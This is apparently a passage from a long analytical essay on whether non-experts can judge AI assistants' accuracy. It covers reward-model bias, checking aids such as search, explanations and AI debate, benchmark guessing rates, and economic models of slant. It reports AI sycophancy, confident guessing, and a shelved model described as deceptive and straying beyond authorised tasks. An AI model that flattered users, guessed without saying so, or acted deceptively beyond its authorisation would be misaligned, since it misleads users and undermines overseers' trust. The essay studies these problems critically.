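The researchers traced part of the problem to the data used to train these reward models. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. They may have chosen it for other reasons, since expert answers tend to contain more jargon, but the reward models seem to have learnt to reward the jargon itself. An assistant trained on these models' scores would then use more jargon than its users want.

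With flattery, by contrast, the reward models didn't exaggerate people's overall preference, because they chose flattering answers about as often as people did. They still disagreed with people on about 41% of individual pairs, so they often favoured flattery in different pairs. The similar overall rates support the view of Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy comes more from raters' preferences than from errors in predicting them. Their theory can't establish this, because it mostly assumes that the reward model matches the raters.

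The people in this study preferred the flattering answer only about half the time. But they were judging replies to opinions attributed to someone else, and they might have preferred flattery more often if the opinions had been their own.

Shapira and colleagues suggest relying less on human ratings and more on written rules or other AI models. That could make flattery worse. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, the models chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, though newer models may do better.

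The researchers also tried to repair the reward models by training them on extra examples in which the worse answer had, for example, more jargon. Overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. For flattery, disagreement rose slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had already rewarded flattery slightly less than people did, and the extra training widened the gap. A company can therefore correct some faults in its reward model without collecting new ratings, but if it wants less flattery than its raters prefer, it has to override their preferences.

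### What people say they want, and what they do

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries to an earlier survey, PRISM, which asked them to describe how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents. Most of the other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter.

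Respondents who mentioned truthfulness didn't all mean the same thing by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. Respondents also disagreed about how human an assistant should seem and how strict its safety rules should be. The answers averaged about 40 words, so the 51% who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Two people who sorted the same sample of answers agreed only moderately, which makes the exact percentages uncertain.

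Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that models still make things up, despite this clear demand for accuracy, because current training methods fail to identify what people want. That may be part of the reason, but a company could know that users want the truth and still fail to get truthful answers by relying on their ratings. If people can barely tell true answers from false ones, their ratings will favour answers that seem true. Naveed and Fain's participants gave lower ratings to the most accurate version under pressure, but they could have sincerely wanted the truth and thought the other versions were giving it to them.

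People who want accurate answers could also check what AI tells them, but many don't. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. This figure doesn't show how often they did so, and skipping the check is reasonable for some tasks, such as writing a birthday message.

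Records of behaviour are more informative. The Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked on one of the summary's sources in only 1% of visits. They could have checked the summary in other ways, and many of the searches were probably trivial. Still, links to sources do little to protect people from a wrong summary if almost nobody opens them.

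If users can recognize accurate assistants, they should be more likely to keep using them. Han and colleagues studied whether users' approval, rather than the assistant's accuracy, predicted who was still using Meta AI in the second week after trying it. When the share of hearts in a person's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they stayed were 8% higher. If 30% of users normally stayed, that would raise the figure to about 31.6%. A similar increase in thumbs-down ratings was associated with 7% lower odds. Both associations are weak and may partly reflect that some people like chatbots more than others do.

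OpenAI's figures also don't show whether people choose the more accurate model. By January 2026 the great majority of ChatGPT use had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, but OpenAI had made the newer model the default, and many people use whatever model appears when they open the app. To find out, researchers would have to watch people choose between assistants that differed in accuracy but had the same price, personality and default settings, whereas GPT-5's launch changed several of these at once.

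### A model that OpenAI held back

Companies also change their plans for reasons unrelated to what users choose. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

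In April 2025, OpenAI overruled its expert testers on GPT-4o because users liked the model. It later promised to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if A/B tests looked good. Its 2026 decision on Astra is consistent with that promise, since it stopped the model because of internal tests before the public could try it.

The reports don't say that Astra was sycophantic or inaccurate, so they don't show that OpenAI would hold back a popular model for flattering its users. The company may also have cared about public opinion, since it had learned in April 2025 how quickly a bad release could become an embarrassment. But users had no chance to reject Astra, and if it had been deceptive in ways they couldn't detect, they might well have rated it highly.

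## What helps non-experts judge better

People who can't recognise a wrong answer by reading it might still catch it with help. Researchers have tried giving them search results, second answers, explanations and debates between AI models. Independent testers also publish scores that could spare users some of the judging.

A good aid helps people reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones. It also has to make them more accurate than they would be if they believed everything the assistant said. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, so is a user who always believes it, and an aid that leaves her right only 80% of the time makes her worse off. An aid is also only useful if people use it without a researcher asking them to.

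### Searching the web

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Google results help people notice false answers. The study used 54 questions from a collection about common misconceptions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. For each question, AI models wrote a true answer, one with a minor error and one with a major error. For the gum question, the true answer was that gum passes through the body, the minor error was that it often blocks the intestines, and the major error was that it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

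Each of the 560 participants rated nine answers, three of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the top three Google results, and a third had to run a search themselves.

| | True answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
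| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered people's ratings of false answers, but people rated true answers higher only when they did the searching themselves. The search results were equally good in both groups, so people may trust confirmation more when they find it themselves. Even after searching, they rated answers with minor errors 3.4 on average, above the middle of the scale.

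Participants in both search groups also rated the models lower overall, at about 3.3 compared with 3.55 in the group without search. The lower ratings were justified, since two-thirds of the answers were false.

Yazan and colleagues found no benefit from visiting websites, probably because they chose facts on which sources conflict. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, about nine in ten sets of search results contained a correct answer. Search seems to help when the web has a clear answer, but current assistants are also least likely to get those questions wrong.

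Search can also lead people who were unsure to a mistaken belief. Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, asked 15 students at the Stevens Institute of Technology to judge ChatGPT's answers to 30 questions about Alzheimer's disease, 28 of which it had answered correctly. The students judged each answer from memory, then again with ten Google results beside it.

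With Google, the students accepted 77% of the right answers, up from 70%. But they also accepted the two wrong answers more often, 22 times out of a possible 30, up from 15. Before they saw the search results, they had been unsure about these wrong answers 12 times and had seldom called them incorrect. Google seems to have removed some of that useful doubt. One of the wrong answers was that tremor is common in Alzheimer's disease. The search results mentioned tremor as a symptom of Parkinson's disease but didn't explain the difference.

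Two wrong answers and 15 students are far too few to prove anything, and the rise in mistaken acceptance narrowly missed statistical significance. But a much larger experiment points the same way. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 hard questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right 75% of the time.

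After their research, participants chose the right answer 74% of the time, and they would have done just as well by believing GPT-4 every time. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became more confident whenever they found support for *any* of GPT-4's claims. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, which people can look up and confirm.

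Half the participants also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. This group scored 73%. Experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to help.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that searching before reading an assistant's answer is better, but the idea deserves a proper test.

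All 15 Stevens students said they used Google to check AI answers, though only seven said they did so frequently or always. The Pew Research Center's browsing records suggest that most people check much less. In the Stevens study, using the search results raised the time per answer from 39 to 82 seconds. The extra time is easy to justify for a question about medication but hard to justify for a casual one, so users would do best to save their searches for answers that matter.

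### Comparing several answers

A user can also ask the same question again or put it to another assistant. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. They then showed participants one, two or three passages by ChatGPT. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave a wrong one, Germany.

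Researchers found that people who read two passages did better on questions about the content when the passages conflicted, after adjusting for how many passages were right and which came first. One participant said the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". With three passages, conflict made no clear difference to scores.

One reason may be that people who saw three passages tended to side with the majority, whether it was right or wrong. When two of the three passages were right, 27 of the 38 people who had started with a different answer switched to the right one (71%). When two were wrong, 11 of the 16 people who had started with the right answer gave it up (69%).

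When every passage gave the same wrong answer, participants saw no conflict that might alert them to the error. Of the 19 people who had known the right answer and then read one, two or three passages that all named Germany, 18 switched to Germany. The researchers presented the task as a reading test, so some may only have been reporting what the passages said. The experiment used only one question, and participants couldn't look anything up.

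The earlier pair of models, right 90% and 85% of the time, shows how much shared errors reduce the value of agreement. Suppose a user asks both models the same yes-or-no question. If both are wrong, they give the same answer.

| | Independent errors | Some shared errors | B wrong wherever A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 78% of questions | 87% | 95% |
| Shared answer is right | 98% of the time | 93% | 89% |

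If two models make errors independently, their agreement is excellent evidence that an answer is correct. But if model A is right 90% of the time and model B makes all of A's mistakes plus some of its own, their agreement doesn't raise the chance that A is right above 90%. Asking the same model twice is probably closer to the second case, since a model that has learnt something false will tend to repeat it.

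Disagreement between answers is more useful. The user still has to find out which answer is wrong, but she knows the question is worth looking up.

Six of the 15 Stevens students said they already checked answers with other AI tools. They were young and mostly studied computing, so the habit is probably rarer among the public. But asking a second assistant takes only a minute, and people may be more willing to do that than to read ten web pages.

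### Explanations

Assistants usually explain their answers without being asked, so almost everyone already uses explanations as an aid. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested how much they help. Eighty people each judged whether 20 claims were true, as half of them were. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia and tried to make them as misleading as possible. Each participant received one of four kinds of help or none. The explanations came from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which judged 78% of the claims correctly.

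| Help that people received | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was right | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Both explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People were about equally accurate overall with explanations (74%) and Wikipedia passages (73%), but they needed only one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the passages. When ChatGPT was wrong (last column), people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Adding the passages didn't clearly prevent this, even though people given both spent as long on each claim as people given only the passages.

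When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then confirmed both facts. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so their users will get fewer such warnings.

Arguments for both sides made people much better at catching ChatGPT's errors, but worse at recognising when it was right. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how often the model is right. If it is right with probability a, people's expected accuracy is

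0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) with one explanation, and 0.73a + 0.56(1 − a) with both sides.

The two methods give equal accuracy when the model is right 60% of the time. If people responded as they did in the experiment, users of a model that is right 95% of the time would judge correctly 84% of the time after hearing one explanation and 72% after hearing both sides. Someone who always believed the model would be right 95% of the time. Hearing both sides of every question is therefore a bad habit with an accurate assistant. It makes more sense when accepting one wrong answer would do far more harm than doubting several right ones, or when the user already has a reason to suspect the answer.

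### Debates between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and can reply to each other, and a judge who couldn't answer the question alone picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the models more knowledge than the judges by showing only the models a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words. They assigned each of two models one of two possible answers to a question about the story, and the models argued for three rounds. Both could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text exactly. Other judges heard from a single adviser, which argued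 for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without any help, 78% of the time after hearing from a single adviser, and 88% of the time after a debate. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. This makes debate valuable if models keep getting better at persuasion.

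The marked quotations were essential. Khan and colleagues concede that without them, a model defending the wrong answer could have invented a different story, and the judge could not have known. The judges were also unusually well prepared, since the researchers trained 30 people, kept 21 and gave them weeks of practice.

Later experiments with less practised judges found smaller benefits. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. Debates raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (61% before and 60% after). Among the sceptics, accuracy rose with both methods, and the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

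The experiment shows how a debate protects people who start with the correct answer, since one side always defends it. When a single adviser argued against that answer, about half of these people gave it up.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 presented arguments on ten little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, but fell from 51% to 49% after hearing from a single adviser.

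The improvement was probably smaller than it looks, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, which could easily be chance with fewer than 100 people in each. But two other groups also read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. Debate probably helped, but people still got about two in five questions wrong. Discussing the debate afterwards made little difference.

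In all three experiments, the single adviser was wrong half the time, so always believing it would have scored 50%, which is easy to beat. Real assistants choose which answer to defend, and they are right much more than half the time.

In their other experiment, which was closer to real use, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each discuss four hard questions with a GPT-3.5 model. They chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's own answer. The two-sided arguments helped when the model was wrong, as in Si and colleagues' experiment.

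A full debate might help more than two short arguments, and GPT-3.5 is now obsolete. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which such a method helped human judges more than seeing a modern model's answer. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, it would make little sense to replace its answers with judgments like those people made after Rahman and colleagues' debates, which were 70% accurate.

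Debate suits a user who already has two conflicting answers and no good reason to prefer either, such as the woman whose assistants disagreed about ibuprofen. She could ask both assistants to rebut each other and quote the official leaflet for lisinopril. She can then check the quotations against the leaflet herself, much as the program checked quotations from the story.

An ordinary user probably wouldn't think to set up a debate, though none of these experiments measured whether people would. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues' participants didn't even ask their chatbot for evidence, and Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes per claim. For debate to help ordinary users, companies will probably have to build it into their assistants, perhaps for questions on which two models disagree.

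### Relying on independent tests

Users can choose an assistant that has done well on independent tests instead of judging every answer themselves. Testers can ask every model the same questions and check far more answers than one person could, which largely solves the problem of small samples. Users also need to look up the results only occasionally, whereas they would have to repeat a search or a debate for each new question. But they can't tell from a test score whether a particular answer is wrong.

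Tests can reveal habits that are hard to notice in ordinary use, such as guessing. In its AA-Omniscience test, the testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of responding "I don't know". The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of these questions.

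| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These differences are large enough to matter to someone who can't check the answers. If a model responds "I don't know", the user can look elsewhere, but she probably won't notice a wrong guess. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that people respond to expressions of uncertainty in a model's answers.

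But the guessing rate is not the share of a model's answers that are wrong, because it ignores the questions that the model gets right. If a model answers a share k of all questions correctly and guesses on a share g of the rest, the share of its answers that are right is

k / (k + g(1 − k)).

The table applies this formula to three invented models, using the highest and lowest guessing rates that Artificial Analysis found.

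| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Guessing rate | 59% | 59% | 4% |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 questions | about 30 | 295 | 20 |
| Questions declined per 1,000 | about 20 | 205 | 480 |
| Share of its answers that are right | 97% | 63% | 96% |

X guesses far more readily than Z, yet its answers are slightly more likely to be true because it can answer many more questions correctly. Z declines nearly half the questions, which would annoy most people but might suit someone who only wants reliable drug information. Arena's fact check measures something closer to the last row, the truth of the claims a model makes. A model can therefore do well on Arena's check and badly on Artificial Analysis's guessing measure without either measure being wrong.

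Tests also disagree because they use different kinds of tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. No model fully met the standard on any task.

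Unlike most standard tests, Epoch's work requires deciding which findings matter and improving a first draft. On its research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Two models that solve set problems equally well can still differ widely at this kind of work.

The 17-point gap is a good reason to prefer Fable 5.2 for research like Epoch's, but it is much weaker evidence about which model answers tax or medical questions better. Hand grading also depends partly on what the graders value. Epoch found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to rely on an assistant's opinion of its own answer, even though that is probably the easiest check for a user to request.

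The most useful test for a user is the one closest to what she wants to do. For facts she can't check, the relevant measures are how often a model's answers are true and how often it guesses. For long reports, hand-graded work is more relevant. Few people are likely to look this closely, and an overall ranking can mislead those who only glance at it. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on Artificial Analysis's general index, but users couldn't tell from that rank how often it guessed.

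## Whether competition rewards truthful or flattering assistants

Markets reward quality when buyers notice it, but users often can't tell how accurate an AI assistant is. Economists have studied markets like this for half a century, first for repairs and medical treatment and later for news. Their models help explain when competition makes sellers more truthful and when it only lowers prices.

### Goods whose quality buyers can't check

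In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when buyers find out how good they are. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, which a shopper can inspect before buying. Wine is an experience good, which a buyer can judge only by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added *credence goods*, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. If a mechanic replaces a gearbox and the car runs well, the owner still doesn't know whether a cheap part would have fixed it.

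An AI assistant supplies experience goods and credence goods in the same chat window.

| Task | When an error shows | What the user learns about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A program that renames files | Within minutes, if it fails | A good deal, at least about obvious faults |
| A forecast of next month's inflation | When the official figure comes out | A little, since one forecast may be lucky |
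| Advice on choosing a pension | Decades later, if ever | Almost nothing, since so much else affects the result |
| The cause of a medieval famine | Only if she reads a historian | Usually nothing |

Companies should face the most pressure to be accurate in the first row and the least in the last. But users tend to carry their trust in an assistant from one task to another, so a company can win users with good code who then also rely on its assistant for history. This does harm if companies work hardest on the answers that users can check, but not if the same training improves both kinds of answer.

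Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested what keeps sellers of credence goods honest. In their experiment, 936 people played buyers and sellers, and only the sellers knew what each buyer needed. Making sellers liable for solving the buyer's problem helped a lot. Letting buyers see which treatment they had received helped much less, and letting sellers build a reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient.

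*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes similar markets in which language models bought and sold. When each buyer and seller dealt only once, liability alone solved the problem. Without liability, markets between people worked much better than markets between AI agents.

These experiments give reason not to rely on competition alone, but their sellers could profit by cheating a particular buyer, whereas an AI company gains nothing from telling someone the wrong cause of a famine. The more likely temptations are to spend too little on accuracy that nobody will notice, or to let the assistant agree with what the user already thinks. The news business is the closest precedent for the second temptation.

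### Readers who like to hear they are right

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers enjoy news that confirms their beliefs and that newspapers can slant stories to suit them. In their example, unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, and two newspapers slant the story without printing anything false. One runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", quotes a gloomy economist and leaves out the earlier rate. The other runs "Turnaround in Sight", quotes an optimist and mentions only the small change.

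In the model, a newspaper receives data d, adds a slant s and reports n = d + s. A reader who believes the true figure is b, and pays a price P, gets

satisfaction = u − c × s² − k × (n − b)² − P,

where u is the basic value of reading the news, c is how much she dislikes slant and k is how much she dislikes being contradicted. The slant that pleases her most is

s = k / (c + k) × (b − d).

Suppose someone plans to open a restaurant and believes 60% of restaurants like hers will survive, but the data show that only 20% will. She will like a report of 40% best if she dislikes slant and contradiction equally, or 30% if she dislikes slant three times as much as contradiction.

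A truthful newspaper can't win over a reader who prefers a slanted report. If all readers share the same belief, two competing newspapers will slant exactly as much as a monopoly would, but charge less. If readers don't mind reports that contradict their beliefs (k = 0), neither a monopoly nor competing newspapers will slant at all. Readers' preferences therefore determine how accurate the reports are, and competition only lowers the price.

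When readers disagree, competing newspapers slant towards opposite extremes, because being different lets each charge more. Someone who reads both can get a roughly unbiased picture, because the biases offset each other. Mullainathan and Shleifer call this person the conscientious reader, and conclude that variety among readers improves accuracy more than competition does.

Much of this model applies to assistants, which can also slant by choosing which true considerations to mention. The model implies that each reader has a preferred amount of slant and dislikes any more than that. This fits the experiments in which people preferred a default assistant to a more critical one but didn't want more flattery than the default gave them.

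One assumption clearly fails, though, because a newspaper prints the same edition for everyone, while an assistant can adapt each answer to the person asking. Each user is then a separate market in which all readers share one belief. If a user tells two assistants that her restaurant will probably succeed, both may slant their estimates of its chances towards 60%, and comparing them will no longer cancel out the bias. She can partly protect herself by asking without giving her opinion, although an assistant that remembers past conversations may already have a record of it.

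The value of c also depends on what users notice. A newspaper reader may feel cheated when a neighbour's paper gives a different account, but a chatbot user rarely sees anyone else's answers. If she never notices slant, she won't think less of her assistant for it. Mullainathan and Shleifer point out that their results would be the same if slant damaged the newspaper's reputation instead of bothering its readers. For an AI company, that damage depends on somebody other than the user noticing the slant.

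### Readers who only want the truth

Flattery can improve a source's reputation even when nobody enjoys it. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) model readers who care only about accuracy but don't know how good a newspaper is. These readers reasonably treat a report that fits their existing beliefs as a sign of quality. Newspapers that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports towards those beliefs, which can leave everyone worse off, including the newspapers.

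An invented example shows how this could happen with an assistant. A user is 80% sure of her answer to a question with two options. She thinks the assistant is equally likely to be a strong one, which is right 95% of the time, or a weak one, which is right 60% of the time. She also assumes it answers honestly. A strong assistant would agree with her 77% of the time and a weak one 56%. She should therefore raise her estimate that the assistant is strong from 50% to 58% if it agrees with her, and lower it to 34% if it disagrees.

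Now suppose the assistant is strong and its evidence contradicts her. If she is right as often as she thinks, there is an 83% chance that she is wrong. But the assistant will look better by agreeing with her if she never learns the truth. If she does learn it, a correct answer raises her estimate of the chance that the assistant is strong to 61%, and a wrong one lowers it to 11%. With these numbers, honesty is better for the assistant's reputation only if she learns the truth more than about 42% of the time.

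*Media Bias and Reputation* therefore predicts less bias where readers get independent evidence of the truth. Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006) illustrates this by comparing weather forecasts, which readers can check the next day, with reports on a foreign war, whose outcome may stay unclear for a long time. Almost nobody accuses newspapers of slanting weather forecasts. An assistant's code is like a forecast because users can run it and see whether it works. Its answer about the medieval famine is even harder for them to check than a war report.

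People judge a source's accuracy partly by which political side it seems to favor. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* reports that more than 35% of American liberals believed National Public Radio's reports were accurate, compared with 20% of conservatives. This gap doesn't show which model is right, since people may also call a source accurate because they enjoy it.

Gentzkow and Shapiro expect competition between independently owned news outlets to reduce bias, presumably because a rival can expose a false report. Competition probably reduces bias less among assistants, because Conlon and Schwardmann found that models from different companies all tend to favour the user's side. A user who takes the same opinion to a second assistant may hear it confirmed again.

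The two models imply different remedies, because better evidence about accuracy would mainly sway users who treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. Most people probably fit both models to some degree. The same person may want the truth about her blood pressure and encouragement about her restaurant.

### Rewarding the less expected answer

Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, are more optimistic about letting users choose. In their model, a user sees answers from two chatbots, as on a voting site. One chatbot has the information it needs, while the other can only produce a plausible answer. Each is rewarded only for being chosen. The user has a rough idea of the right answer and wants to choose the informed chatbot.

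If only one answer fits the user's rough idea of the truth, she knows which chatbot is informed. If both fit, she can't tell, and the outcome depends on how she chooses between them. If she picks at random, the uninformed chatbot does best with a safe, middling answer, because that is the most likely to fit. If she favours the less expected answer, safe guesses lose their advantage, so the uninformed chatbot's guesses vary as widely as the true answers do. The informed chatbot then does best by telling the truth.

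If the user breaks ties this way, she picks the informed chatbot with probability

1 − e/2 + e²/6,

where e measures how far off her rough idea can be. If answers run from 0 to 100, for example, and her idea can be off by up to 50 points, then e = 1 and she chooses correctly 67% of the time. If it can be off by up to 25 points, she chooses correctly 79% of the time, and with a limit of 5 points the figure is 95%. Users who already know more gain more certainty from the same pair of chatbots, so access to AI could widen the gap in who knows the right answer.

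A user with no better way to choose loses nothing by favouring the less expected answer. But she has no incentive to do so, and the experiments on agreement suggest that many people do the opposite. The model shows only that competition for users' approval can support truthful answers.

Hörner and Onuchic find that safe guesses also return, to some extent, in more realistic versions of the model, where correct answers cluster around what people expect or one chatbot starts with a better reputation. In the second case, the trusted chatbot makes safe guesses when it doesn't have the answer. A market leader might therefore tell users what they expect to hear on the questions it can't answer.

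### When being truthful pays

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. It is an invented illustration, not an established economic result. Suppose a share L of users follow reliable information about accuracy and ignore flattery. The rest notice differences in accuracy only with strength 2q − 1, the same factor that shrank the better model's lead in votes, where q is the chance of picking the right answer when only one model has it. They also respond to agreement. Making an assistant more truthful then wins more approval than it loses if

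[L + (1 − L)(2q − 1)] × a × (accuracy gained) > (1 − L) × b × (agreement lost),

where a and b are the weights that users put on accuracy and agreement.

In a hypothetical example, a company could train its assistant to stand by its answers when users push back. On those questions, the assistant would be right 5 percentage points more often and agree with users 20 points less often. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, users would give up five points of agreement for one point of accuracy they could see. The table compares two markets that differ only in what users know.

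| | Consumer app | Business service |
|---|---|---|
| Users who follow accuracy information (L) | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that other users pick the right answer (q) | 60% | 70% |
| Approval gained from accuracy | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Approval lost from disagreement | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| More truthful version | Loses | Wins |

Consumers in this example value accuracy as much as businesses do, but they reward the less truthful assistant because they mostly can't tell the difference. L would have to rise from 5% to more than 37.5% for the truthful version to win in the consumer market. Alternatively, the other users would have to pick the right answer about 87% of the time, far more often than most non-experts do in experiments.

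The result also depends heavily on b, which probably changes with how agreeable the assistant already is. If people don't want more flattery than default assistants give them, b is close to zero above that level, so a company gains little by adding more. Below that level b is positive, so a company that makes its assistant more critical may lose users. Competition would then keep assistants about as agreeable as they are now, even if a less agreeable one would be more accurate.

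The inequality weights all users equally, but companies care about revenue. It might be better to interpret L as the share of revenue from customers who follow accuracy information, which would make large customers especially important.

### Buyers who measure, and rivals with different biases

Businesses can check many more answers than individuals can. An insurer choosing between two assistants could run both on 5,000 old claims whose correct outcomes it already knows. That is easily enough to distinguish the 90% and 85% accurate models in the earlier example. If the insurer then signs a large contract, the winning company is paid for accuracy, and it may use the same model in its consumer app.

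Even a minority of careful buyers can protect the others when the seller can't tell who is careful. A greengrocer who doesn't know which customers weigh their apples at home has to use honest scales for everyone. Similarly, a pharmacist who uses an ordinary chatbot and publicises its mistakes about drugs may improve the answers that everyone else gets.

Reputation gives companies another reason to be careful. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days of users' complaints. But this reason applies only to companies with a reputation to lose. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) makes this point about companies that charge by the token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. Customers can't easily check the token count, and smaller providers have less reputation to lose by inflating it.

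*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a user can do well by choosing among biased assistants, provided the biases offset one another. In its hypothetical example, a doctor uses AI assistants from companies with ties to drug manufacturers. Every assistant favours good treatment, but each also favours its own sponsor's drugs. If all the relevant manufacturers take part, one assistant's bias towards a drug offsets the others' bias against it, and the average of the companies' goals is the doctor's own goal.

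More generally, let u be the user's goal and U₁, U₂ and so on the companies' goals, each a score from 0 to 1 for every possible outcome. The condition is that some weighted average of the companies' goals, apart from a constant, stays within ε of hers:

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε.

Suppose a user tests every assistant and then uses only the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that, once no company can do better by changing its assistant, her benefit is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her. If ε is 0.05, for example, the shortfall is at most 0.10.

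If a user were much worse off than she would be with the ideal assistant, any company could win her over by offering it. Since none does, each company must like the present outcome at least as much as the ideal one. The user's goal is nearly an average of the companies' goals, so she can't be much worse off than she would be with the ideal assistant.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether the condition is realistic. They gave a language model 100 versions of an instruction to rate films and compared the ratings with people's. The best weighted combination of the versions had about 75% less error than the best single version. A plain average did worse than the best single version, so averaging several assistants' answers wouldn't have worked. In small simulations of the competition, adding a second company often improved the user's result substantially.

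This argument is strong for sponsored drugs but weaker for flattery, because biases cancel only when they point in different directions. If every company wants both to help its user and to keep her chatting, any average of their goals will include keeping her chatting, no matter how many companies there are.

The theorem also assumes that companies care what the user ends up doing, such as which drug she prescribes, but not whether she picks their assistant. Real companies care a great deal about being picked. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they model only one kind of user and assume she makes the best possible use of the assistants. The insurer with 5,000 old claims comes fairly close to that ideal, unlike someone who has asked two chatbots 20 questions.

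### Personalisation, engagement and lock-in

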